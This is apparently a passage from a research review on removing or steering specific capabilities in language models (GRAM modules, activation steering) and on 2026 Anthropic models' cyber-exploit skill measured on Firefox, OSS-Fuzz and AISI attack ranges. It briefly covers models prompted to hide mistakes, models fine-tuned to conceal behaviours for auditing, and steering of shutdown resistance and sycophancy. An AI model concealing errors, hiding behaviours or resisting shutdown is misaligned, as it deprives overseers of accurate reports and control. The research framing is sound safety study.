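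Moving knowledge after a model has learned it is more difficult. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a pretrained model. With SGTM's rule alone, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on a test of hazardous knowledge after those parts were deleted. The rule keeps new knowledge out of the original weights but does not remove what they already contain. The full method reduced the score to 64.3 per cent before a final clean-up step. The deletion also removed knowledge of related subjects.

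Gradient routing can target behaviours as well as fields of knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to unwanted behaviour in models with up to 32 billion weights.

### How GRAM works

*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extend this idea to several subjects at once. Each MLP layer has a large core and one small extra module for every restricted subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

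*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*).

*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. The other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The core and the virology module make predictions together on a batch of virology text. Training on the batch always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of this joint project, describes the core's weights as temporarily frozen at this step, but in the experiments they were frozen for only part of the virology text.

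The core learns from every batch of general text. The researchers sometimes switch on a random module and let it learn too, which trains the core to work with or without modules.

When the model is in use, the developer switches off the modules for subjects that a user is not allowed to access. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions from one training run.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express a model's loss on a subject as an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on the subject as training proceeds. To these points they fit a curve,

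*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^−*α*,

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants. From the curve they can find the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. The *compute ratio* of another model is

(step at which the baseline reached that model's loss) / (step at which the baseline reached its own final loss).

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss curve is *L*(*s*) = 10*s*^−0.2, so its final loss is 1.58. A model with a module switched off has a loss of 1.75 on the missing subject. The baseline reached that loss at step (10/1.75)⁵ ≈ 6,100, so the compute ratio is 6,100/10,000 = 0.61. With the module off, the model predicts text on this subject as well as the baseline did after 61 per cent of its training.

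A ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing compared with the baseline, and a ratio near 0 means it has lost almost everything. A ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean the model has kept 61 per cent of its knowledge, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. In this example, the last 39 per cent of training reduced the loss by only about a tenth.

### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories, using a small model with 26 million weights. The stories covered 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and stories on the other 44 formed the core data. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data, one on only the core topics and four on the core topics plus one extra topic each.

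With only the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, the same as filtering. On stories about a deadline, one of the forgotten topics, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Averaged over all five versions, the core scored 0.94 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering.

Removal worked unusually well for deadlines. The table shows the compute ratios averaged over the topics. "Adapters" means training a model on the core topics and then adding a LoRA adapter for each extra topic.

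| Method | Core | Kept topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering on every measure. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories. Unlearning looked reasonable at first, but retraining restored nearly all of the capability it had removed.

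The models' stories illustrate what a ratio like this means in practice. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM's model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it still told a story, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

The researchers also varied how often the core learns from the restricted topics. Going from never to always raised the score on the forgotten topics from 0.69 to 0.89 and the core's score from 0.90 to 0.97. So restricted stories make the model better at other stories too, just as the biology articles on Wikipedia helped with medicine. A developer who wants to remove the restricted topics more completely has to give up some of that benefit.

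### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment used a model with 800 million weights and more realistic data. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general scientific papers. The model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a programming language that stood in for specialised code), each with about 40 million tokens of its own. The researchers put general papers in the core so that deleting a module would remove knowledge of its field rather than familiarity with the format of scientific papers.

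GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on the core, the kept subjects and the removed subjects, using a fifth of the total training compute. Virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. When the researchers gradually turned a module up from zero to full strength, the score on that module's subject rose steadily while the core score stayed near 1. Retraining mostly reversed the effect of unlearning here too.

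GRAM removed far more of the restricted knowledge than filtering did when labels were incomplete. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, so filtering could remove only the restricted text that was still labeled. The model then scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Its core score was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers suspect that absorption explains GRAM's stronger removal, but they haven't tested this.

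Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only the core and virology in each. Scores on these stayed close to the baseline at every size, while scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small model's skill at predicting, say, a physics paper comes mostly from knowing general English, which the core data teaches just as well. A larger model learns more actual physics, so removing the subject lowers its score more.

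This trend is encouraging, but the evidence for the largest models is limited to one training run each at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score was also unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

Larger models were also harder to retrain on the removed subjects, partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers retrained every model on about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly 22 per cent of the smallest model's original training text on each subject but only 0.2 per cent of the largest model's. An attacker with a larger model might use more data.

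### Removing a label or removing an ability

GRAM's results measure how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues point out that loss is a good guide to performance on tasks but may not capture it fully. A model with a ratio of 0.7 on cybersecurity papers might be useless at breaking into a computer, or nearly as good at it as before. The medical exams in Rathi and Radford's study are closer to a test of ability, but that study evaluated filtering rather than GRAM.

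Each document's subject label was also based on its source. The "cybersecurity" documents were research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. The core was still trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity module. If Claude Mythos Preview did learn to hack mainly from general training in coding and reasoning, deleting a module trained on security papers might leave much of that skill in place. Leaving security material out of training has the same problem.

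Damage to neighbouring subjects may also not show up in the core score. The score covers web text, code and papers on many topics, so a loss confined to immunology would hardly change it. Shilov and colleagues measured neighbouring subjects separately and found that performance on them fell. Without a similar test of GRAM, we can't tell whether deleting virology leaves knowledge of medicine intact.

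Anthropic says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and that it has not used GRAM in its production models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) repeats a related warning about unlearning, that capabilities are hard to define or link to particular data. GRAM avoids this difficulty by using labels to define the capability. This works for alien stories, where the label matches what is to be removed, but it is less convincing for hacking, which a model can learn from text that nobody would label as dangerous.

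### Several removals at once

A developer may need to withhold a model's biology, chemistry and hacking capabilities from the same user. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studied whether such restrictions can be combined without interfering with each other. The researchers adapted two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, so that each of many weight matrices has a dial. Turning a dial down removes some of the matrix's components, always in the same order. Qwen3 has 84 dials with ten levels each, giving 10⁸⁴ possible settings.

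For each hazardous subject, the researchers searched for a setting that lowers the model's score on that subject and preserves its other scores. To combine two settings, they took the lower level of each dial. They used half of the test questions for the search and the other half for the final results.

The removals were weak. On the final questions, the settings for Qwen3 lowered the biology score by 3.8 of a possible 40.1 points above chance, and the chemistry score by 5.3 of a possible 22.8. The cyber setting raised the cyber score by 1 point. The chemistry setting had seemed to remove 16 points on the questions used for the search, so most of its apparent success came from choosing the setting that happened to do best on those questions.

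The small effects held up fairly well when the restrictions were combined. On the final questions, adding further restrictions never reversed more than 2.4 points of an earlier one's effect. But the model's other abilities held up less well. In SmolLM2, no single setting changed the score on distant subjects such as philosophy and US history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

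Vanagas and colleagues explain how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a model scores the right answer 10 points above its nearest rival, and each of two settings reduces that margin by 6. Either setting alone leaves a margin of 4, so the answer is still right, but both together leave a margin of −2, so the answer is wrong. If every question were like this one, either setting alone would leave the test score unchanged, but both together would reduce it to zero. Perfect test scores after each separate removal therefore put no limit on how far the score could fall when the removals are combined.

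GRAM's modules seem to combine better. The model did equally well on the kept subjects with the other modules on or off, and with up to 20 removable story topics, the core score stayed at about 0.88. But Roland and colleagues measured loss, which can rise slightly without changing which answer the model ranks highest. Small increases from several deletions might still add up to wrong answers on an exam. A developer with four modules would therefore have to test each of the 16 possible versions it planned to release on actual tasks.

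## Does steering one behaviour at run time change others?

Unlearning, filtering and removable modules produce a model with different weights. *Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during the forward pass, so a developer can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next. Researchers can also use it to test separability easily, by strengthening or weakening one behaviour and measuring how others change.

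In the simplest method, the steering vector *v* is a difference between two average activations, like a persona vector. For flattery, it is the average over a set of flattering answers minus the average over a set of frank ones. While the model is running, a researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *h* at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 2) for frank ones, so *v* = (2, −1). With *α* = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 3.5). A negative *α* pushes the activation towards frankness.

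A larger *α* usually strengthens the target behaviour, up to a point. It also moves the activations further from those the later layers processed in training and amplifies every other difference between the two sets of examples. If the flattering answers were longer, steering towards flattery may make answers longer too.

### Eleven kinds of side effect

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. They used two Google models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. The aim was to get a given concept into the model's answers, and a judge model scored from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared. They tested most methods on 500 concepts.

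The researchers tracked eleven side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency;
- general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, and obedience to precise instructions;
- accuracy on TruthfulQA, and two measures of social bias;
- the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and the rate of refusals of harmless ones.

They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

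Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. A-PSR, a method that learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average side effect of 0.12. Some steering methods had stronger effects than a well-written prompt, but none of those also had smaller average side effects.

The table gives results for 50 concepts on the larger model, with each method at its best overall strength. All three scales run from 0 to 2.

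| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Difference of averages, shuffled examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The simple method described above had less than half the effect of the tailored prompt and about ten times the loss of relevance. Some loss is part of the task, because the model has to mention the concept even where it doesn't fit the question, but the tailored prompt shows that the loss can be small. The comparison may be a little unfair to methods that steer a single layer, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models, which is 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model and 48 per cent through the larger.

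An average of eleven measures can also hide a large change in the one that a safety evaluator cares about. If steering raised the rate of unsafe answers from 5 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, the average side effect would be only 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's. Yang and colleagues checked a million random weightings of the measures. Almost no method beat the tailored prompt on both effect and side effects when the weights were fairly even. But when most of the weight fell on a few measures, at least one method did in about one in nine weightings for the smaller model and one in thirteen for the larger. An evaluator who worries only about jailbreaks is giving most of the weight to a few measures, and so should look at the separate results.

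Weak steering sometimes improved a measure it wasn't aimed at. On the smaller model, some vectors raised general knowledge scores slightly, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A general disturbance of the network would probably do similar damage in both directions, so these vectors seem to affect something the model uses to answer the knowledge test.

One way to reduce side effects is to steer only the tokens that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave two larger models, with 70 and 27 billion weights, system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes, then steered them towards honesty. Their most robust method measures each token's position *ρ* along the honesty direction and leaves the token alone if *ρ* is above a boundary *m*. Otherwise it adds 2*α*(*m*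 − *ρ*) along that direction. With *m* = 1 and *α* = 1, a token at −1 moves to 3, its mirror image across the boundary, while a token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1. On the 70-billion-weight model, both this method and uniform steering restored much of the lost honesty, but uniform steering did more damage to general capabilities.

### A budget for lost capability

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asks how strongly a developer can steer a model while keeping the loss of capability within a limit set in advance. The study covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to shutdown, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj measures each behaviour by the probability that a model assigns to the answer showing that behaviour in a two-option question.

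For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three capability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On every test, even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score had to be within the limit. He then fixed the settings and repeated the measurements on new questions.

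| Budget (points) | Settings with any steering (of 56) | Behaviour and capability both held up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the tightest budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 settings, but only nine passed the capability tests again. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may be noise. Suppose steering changes 3 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval reaches about 0.9 points below the measured change, so the setting fails a one-point budget about 39 per cent of the time. With three tests to pass, it would fail more often than not.

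Passing the three tests also did not protect other abilities. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, far outside the budget. Each setting was tested on only 64 of these problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The protected tests only required the model to choose between given answers, while the mathematics problems required it to write out a solution, which gives a small disturbance many chances to cause an error.

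Steering that worked on multiple-choice answers didn't always work on free-text answers either. Steering for or against sycophancy moved free-text answers in the intended direction. But when a judge model scored hallucination from 0 to 4, the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the researcher steered towards hallucination or away from it.

### The meaning of a direction and the size of the push

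Like the test-awareness experiment, a steering experiment needs control vectors. Raj used three kinds, with 20 directions of each kind for every distinct setting:

- *Random directions of equal length* test whether the size of the push is enough. This is a weak control, because a network may largely ignore most random directions.
- *Shuffled labels* keep the same examples but randomly swap which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour.
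- *Directions of equal disruption* are random directions scaled until they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does, measured by KL divergence.

The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average for every type of control stayed between −1.1 and 1.4 points in every model. So the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just the size of the disturbance. Individual control vectors could still have sizeable effects. In about a quarter of settings, the real vector's effect was no larger than those of the top few per cent of shuffled vectors. A shuffled vector can by chance point partly along the real one, or against it, so it may keep some of the original meaning.

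These controls tested only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether the loss of *capability* also depends on the vector's direction, or whether an equally disruptive random vector would have caused the same loss. The last row of the earlier table suggests that direction matters for side effects too, since the vector made from shuffled examples reduced relevance and fluency only slightly. But Yang and colleagues didn't match the two vectors for how much they disrupted the output. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the matched controls on the capability tests as well.

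### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every steering vector for every possible side effect takes a lot of computation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours in three open models, then tried to predict the results without steering. They generated about 128,000 steered answers per model, and a judge model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

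Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a very small check, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. One pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variation. Many vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as giving examples or taking initiative changed as well. If steering for clarity also makes a model show more initiative, the cause may therefore be a general change in how much the model writes.

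Researchers often use the cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of its refinements explained 23 per cent. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

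Raj found something similar with different models and behaviours. The rank correlation between the cosine and the side effect was 0.29 with their signs kept, but only 0.04 between their absolute values. A small cosine therefore does not indicate a small side effect. This matters for safety checks that compare a new vector with the model's refusal direction. In the 67-behaviour study, vectors closer to the refusal direction did not increase refusals more.

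The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues treats the two behaviours differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, it learns a matrix *W* that predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a *probe* *r*ⱼ that reads behaviour *j* from the later activations. The predicted effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*Wv*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ.

Suppose *v*ᵢ = (1, 0) and *r*ⱼ = (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so a direct comparison predicts no effect. If *W* turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the forecast is 0.8.

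The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a new vector, as a rank correlation with the measured effects.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

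The forecast does better than the cosine but is far from the limit. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 75 per cent for the cosine and 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The difference between the forecast and the cosine was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the forecast's results as substantially better than simple baselines.

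For safety work, missed effects matter more. An auditor who tested only the tenth of effects that the forecast flagged would catch just 18 to 23 per cent of those that turned out to be among the largest. If the forecast flagged half of all effects, the auditor would still miss around a third of the largest. Auditors could use the forecast to help decide what to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify skipping tests.

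### Why perpendicular directions can interact

A developer might try to prevent side effects by making two steering vectors perpendicular, removing from one its component along the other. In the Vietnamese experiment with Qwen, choosing safety features perpendicular to the language features kept the output in Vietnamese. But Ong and colleagues cite work on personality traits in which perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other.

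The two vectors are perpendicular only at the layer where the developer adds them, and later layers can mix them again. Let an activation be (*x*, *y*), and suppose the later layers compute two behaviours as

A = *x* and B = *y* − 2 max(0, *x* − 1).

Steering A can change B even though their steering vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular and so have a cosine of zero. Starting from (0, 3), steering A with *α* = 1 leaves B at 3, but *α* = 2 lowers B to 1 and *α* = 3 lowers it to −1. The side effect appears only above a certain strength, and steering B never changes A.

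More generally, a small push changes B by about *α*∇B(*h*) · *v*. To leave B unchanged, *v* must be perpendicular to the gradient of B, which may not point the same way as B's steering vector. If the later layers were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and one correction would work for every prompt. In a nonlinear network, the gradient changes with the activation. In this example it is (0, 1) when *x* is below 1 and (−2, 1) when *x* is above 1, so a correction that works for one prompt or strength can fail for another.

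### What an evaluator can infer

Suppose an evaluator uses a vector to steer a model away from sycophancy, and the model starts to refuse more harmful requests. With good controls, she can conclude that this vector, at this layer and strength, raises refusals on these prompts. But the vector may also encode caution, brevity or a formal tone, so she can't yet conclude that sycophancy had been causing the model to comply. The same doubt applies to vectors for test awareness.

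To narrow down the explanation, she would run shuffled and equally disruptive directions on the refusal test as well as the sycophancy test. She would try several strengths and both signs, and check whether refusals still change when answers have similar lengths. She would also build a second sycophancy vector from examples on other subjects, to see whether the result depends on one set of examples. If the model also becomes less fluent, she has to check whether the answers counted as refusals really are refusals.

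Finding no change in refusals would be weaker evidence. The large study by Ong and colleagues could typically detect only side effects larger than about 0.1 points on its scale. Stronger steering or different prompts might also reveal an effect that a first test missed, and backup components in the model may compensate for the change. A developer who plans to release a steered model should therefore test it with the exact vector and strength that users will get.

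Steering needs fewer controls when the evaluator only wants leads to investigate. Herbster and colleagues report that their honesty vector doubled the rate at which they found hidden behaviours on AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to conceal something. A steered model may describe a behaviour that the original model doesn't have, but the evaluator can check by switching the steering off and testing for that behaviour.

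## What happened when developers held back cyber capability?

Most of the experiments on removing or steering one ability used models much weaker than the leading commercial ones. In 2026 Anthropic faced the same problem with its best models. Many of its customers want a model that writes good software, but one that is also good at breaking into software could do a lot of harm. Three of its models from that year provide a rough test of whether a model can have the first skill without the second. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skill. It tried to reduce that skill while training Claude Opus 4.7, and it says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity.

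### Did Mythos Preview need security training?

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give first-hand support to the report that the model's hacking skill was a by-product of other training. They add that the same general improvements made the model better at repairing software flaws. If they are right, coding and hacking skills are hard to separate.

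The hacking skill appeared suddenly. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, was good at finding flaws but could rarely turn one into an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. Anthropic tested this on Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with known flaws. In 250 attempts, Opus 4.6 produced 2 exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on open-source software, Opus 4.6 never reached the highest of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview reached it on ten targets.

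The Firefox figures are better evidence of how reliably the model exploits flaws than of how many different flaws it can exploit. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The model could exploit four distinct flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Targeted training could also explain such a jump. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic had also built test environments for its safety evaluations, which it could have turned into training tasks.

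But the size of the jump is weak evidence for targeted training, because an exploit counts as complete only if every step works. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance from about 79 to about 98 per cent would raise the success rate for the whole exploit from 0.8 to 72 per cent. A general gain in reliability could therefore produce a large jump in hacking success.

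Outsiders lack the data and checkpoints to settle the question, and the two explanations may be more similar than they sound. Ordinary programming practice includes tracing crashes and repairing unsafe code, and whether such tasks count as security training depends partly on labelling.

### An attempt to lower one skill

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 about a week after Mythos Preview. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than other abilities. The announcement gives no details of the methods or their effect. Some press accounts went further than the announcement. For example, gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* reported that Anthropic had deliberately constrained these capabilities.

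The table compares the three models. The cyber scores come from the blogger thezvi's summary of Opus 4.7's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The coding scores come from gentic.news for Opus 4.7 and from Bennett (2026), *Claude Mythos Preview*, for the other two.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (coding) | 80.8% | 87.6% | 93.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
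| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 (complete exploits) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

(SWE-bench has several versions. The figure for Opus 4.7 is for the one called Verified, and Bennett doesn't specify a version.)

At first sight, Anthropic succeeded in holding back Opus 4.7's cyber capability. Coding improved by about 7 points while the cyber scores hardly moved. Other abilities improved too. The Decoder reports that the score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend for Claude models.

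However, the cyber tests were poorly suited to detecting a reduction. Opus 4.6 scored almost the maximum on Cybench and almost zero on complete Firefox exploits, where the two models' scores amount to 2 and 3 successes in 250 attempts. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so chance could easily produce a one-point difference between equally good models.

CyberGym also shows how much a score can depend on how the developer runs the test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave Opus 4.6 a score of 67 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a note in the system card for Opus 4.7 puts Opus 4.6 at 74 per cent. Compared with the older figure, Opus 4.7 would seem to have gained 6 points.

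However, partial success on the Firefox test rose from 22.8 per cent of attempts for Opus 4.6 to 45.2 per cent for Opus 4.7, despite Anthropic's efforts to hold back cyber capability.

Judging the attempt requires knowing how Opus 4.7 would have scored without it, which can be roughly estimated from the table. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 is about halfway between the other two models. If CyberGym scores rose in step with coding scores, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 79 per cent, 6 points higher than it did. But this estimate rests on a line through only two models. If Mythos Preview did have targeted security training, the line is too steep and the shortfall is smaller or absent. The scores are therefore compatible with a modest selective reduction or none.

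### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 followed in July. In its system card, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvements. This is a weaker claim than that Anthropic kept such material out of training. The card doesn't describe filtering security texts from the training data, and the model presumably learned from plenty of code.

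The card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, its predecessor from May, and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off its usual safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what users can get from them.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
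| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, these results are the best evidence in the sequence for entanglement. Even without deliberate security training, Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits in more than half of its attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too risky for general release, did so in 72 per cent of attempts in the same test three and a half months earlier.

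Anthropic evidently didn't rely on holding back cyber capability to prevent misuse. Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general sale. The main difference is that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, because programmers need this to make their software safer. A classifier screens the model's activations for signs of harmful requests and passes suspicious cases to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them.

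Opus 5 was still well behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits. This skill mattered most to Anthropic, since Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name building complete attacks as their main concern about Mythos Preview. General capability doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests, sometimes better, and about equal at AI research.

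Mythos 5 might have had security training that Opus 5 lacked, or it might be better at long tasks in a way the general tests don't measure. If an exploit takes 20 equally difficult steps, as assumed earlier, the two Firefox scores correspond to success rates of about 97 and 99 per cent per step. A difference that small could be hard to notice on a general test and still have a large effect on complete exploits.

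Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not as good at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results support this, although both models may be close to the test's maximum score. The Firefox results are less relevant to finding flaws because the model starts with a collection of known crashes. Partial success on that test measures the ability to choose a promising crash and begin exploiting it.

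### The 32-step network range

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are the main evidence from outside the company. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

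In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean the model had gained new capabilities since its launch. But according to Epoch AI, the first results came from an early internal checkpoint, and the stronger version was the one Anthropic's partners had been using since April.

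Early checkpoints of Opus 5 completed the range in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings that Anthropic reproduces in its system card. This confirms reports that a model without deliberate security training could complete the range, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 was better at it than Mythos Preview. If two equally good models finished 14 of 20 attempts between them, their results would differ by at least two about 63 per cent of the time. Even the difference between 8 and 3 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. AISI judges Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to be similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

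Opus 5's results on two other ranges were mixed. On one with basic security defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. On the range built around industrial equipment, Opus 5 never finished, though on average it got further than Mythos 5 and not as far as Mythos Preview. AISI had declined to draw strong conclusions from Mythos Preview's first failure on that range, and this caution was justified, because the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

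Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests but did much worse in Anthropic's exploit tests, possibly because the tasks differ. AISI builds its cyber ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can make a lot of progress by planning well and using known methods. Anthropic's tests require the model to develop exploits itself. "Cyber capability" covers several skills, and a developer may hold back one more than another.

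The ranges are also easier than most real targets, because nobody defends the simulated networks during an attack and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

### Is the skill more than general capability predicts?

Judging whether a model's cyber skill is unusual requires comparing it with the model's general capability. Epoch AI has made a cyber version of its general capability index. The cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

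These figures compare each model with the level expected from its release date, so they don't show whether its cyber skill was ahead of its other skills. Mythos Preview was also above the previous trend on Anthropic's index of general capability, so part of its seven-month lead probably comes from greater general capability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's cyber score is usually 2 points below its general score. A new model has a general score of 165 and a cyber score of 167, while other models released at that time average 157 on the cyber index. The new model is 10 points ahead for its date. A model with its general score would usually have a cyber score of 163, so general capability accounts for 6 of those points and the other 4 are specific to cyber.

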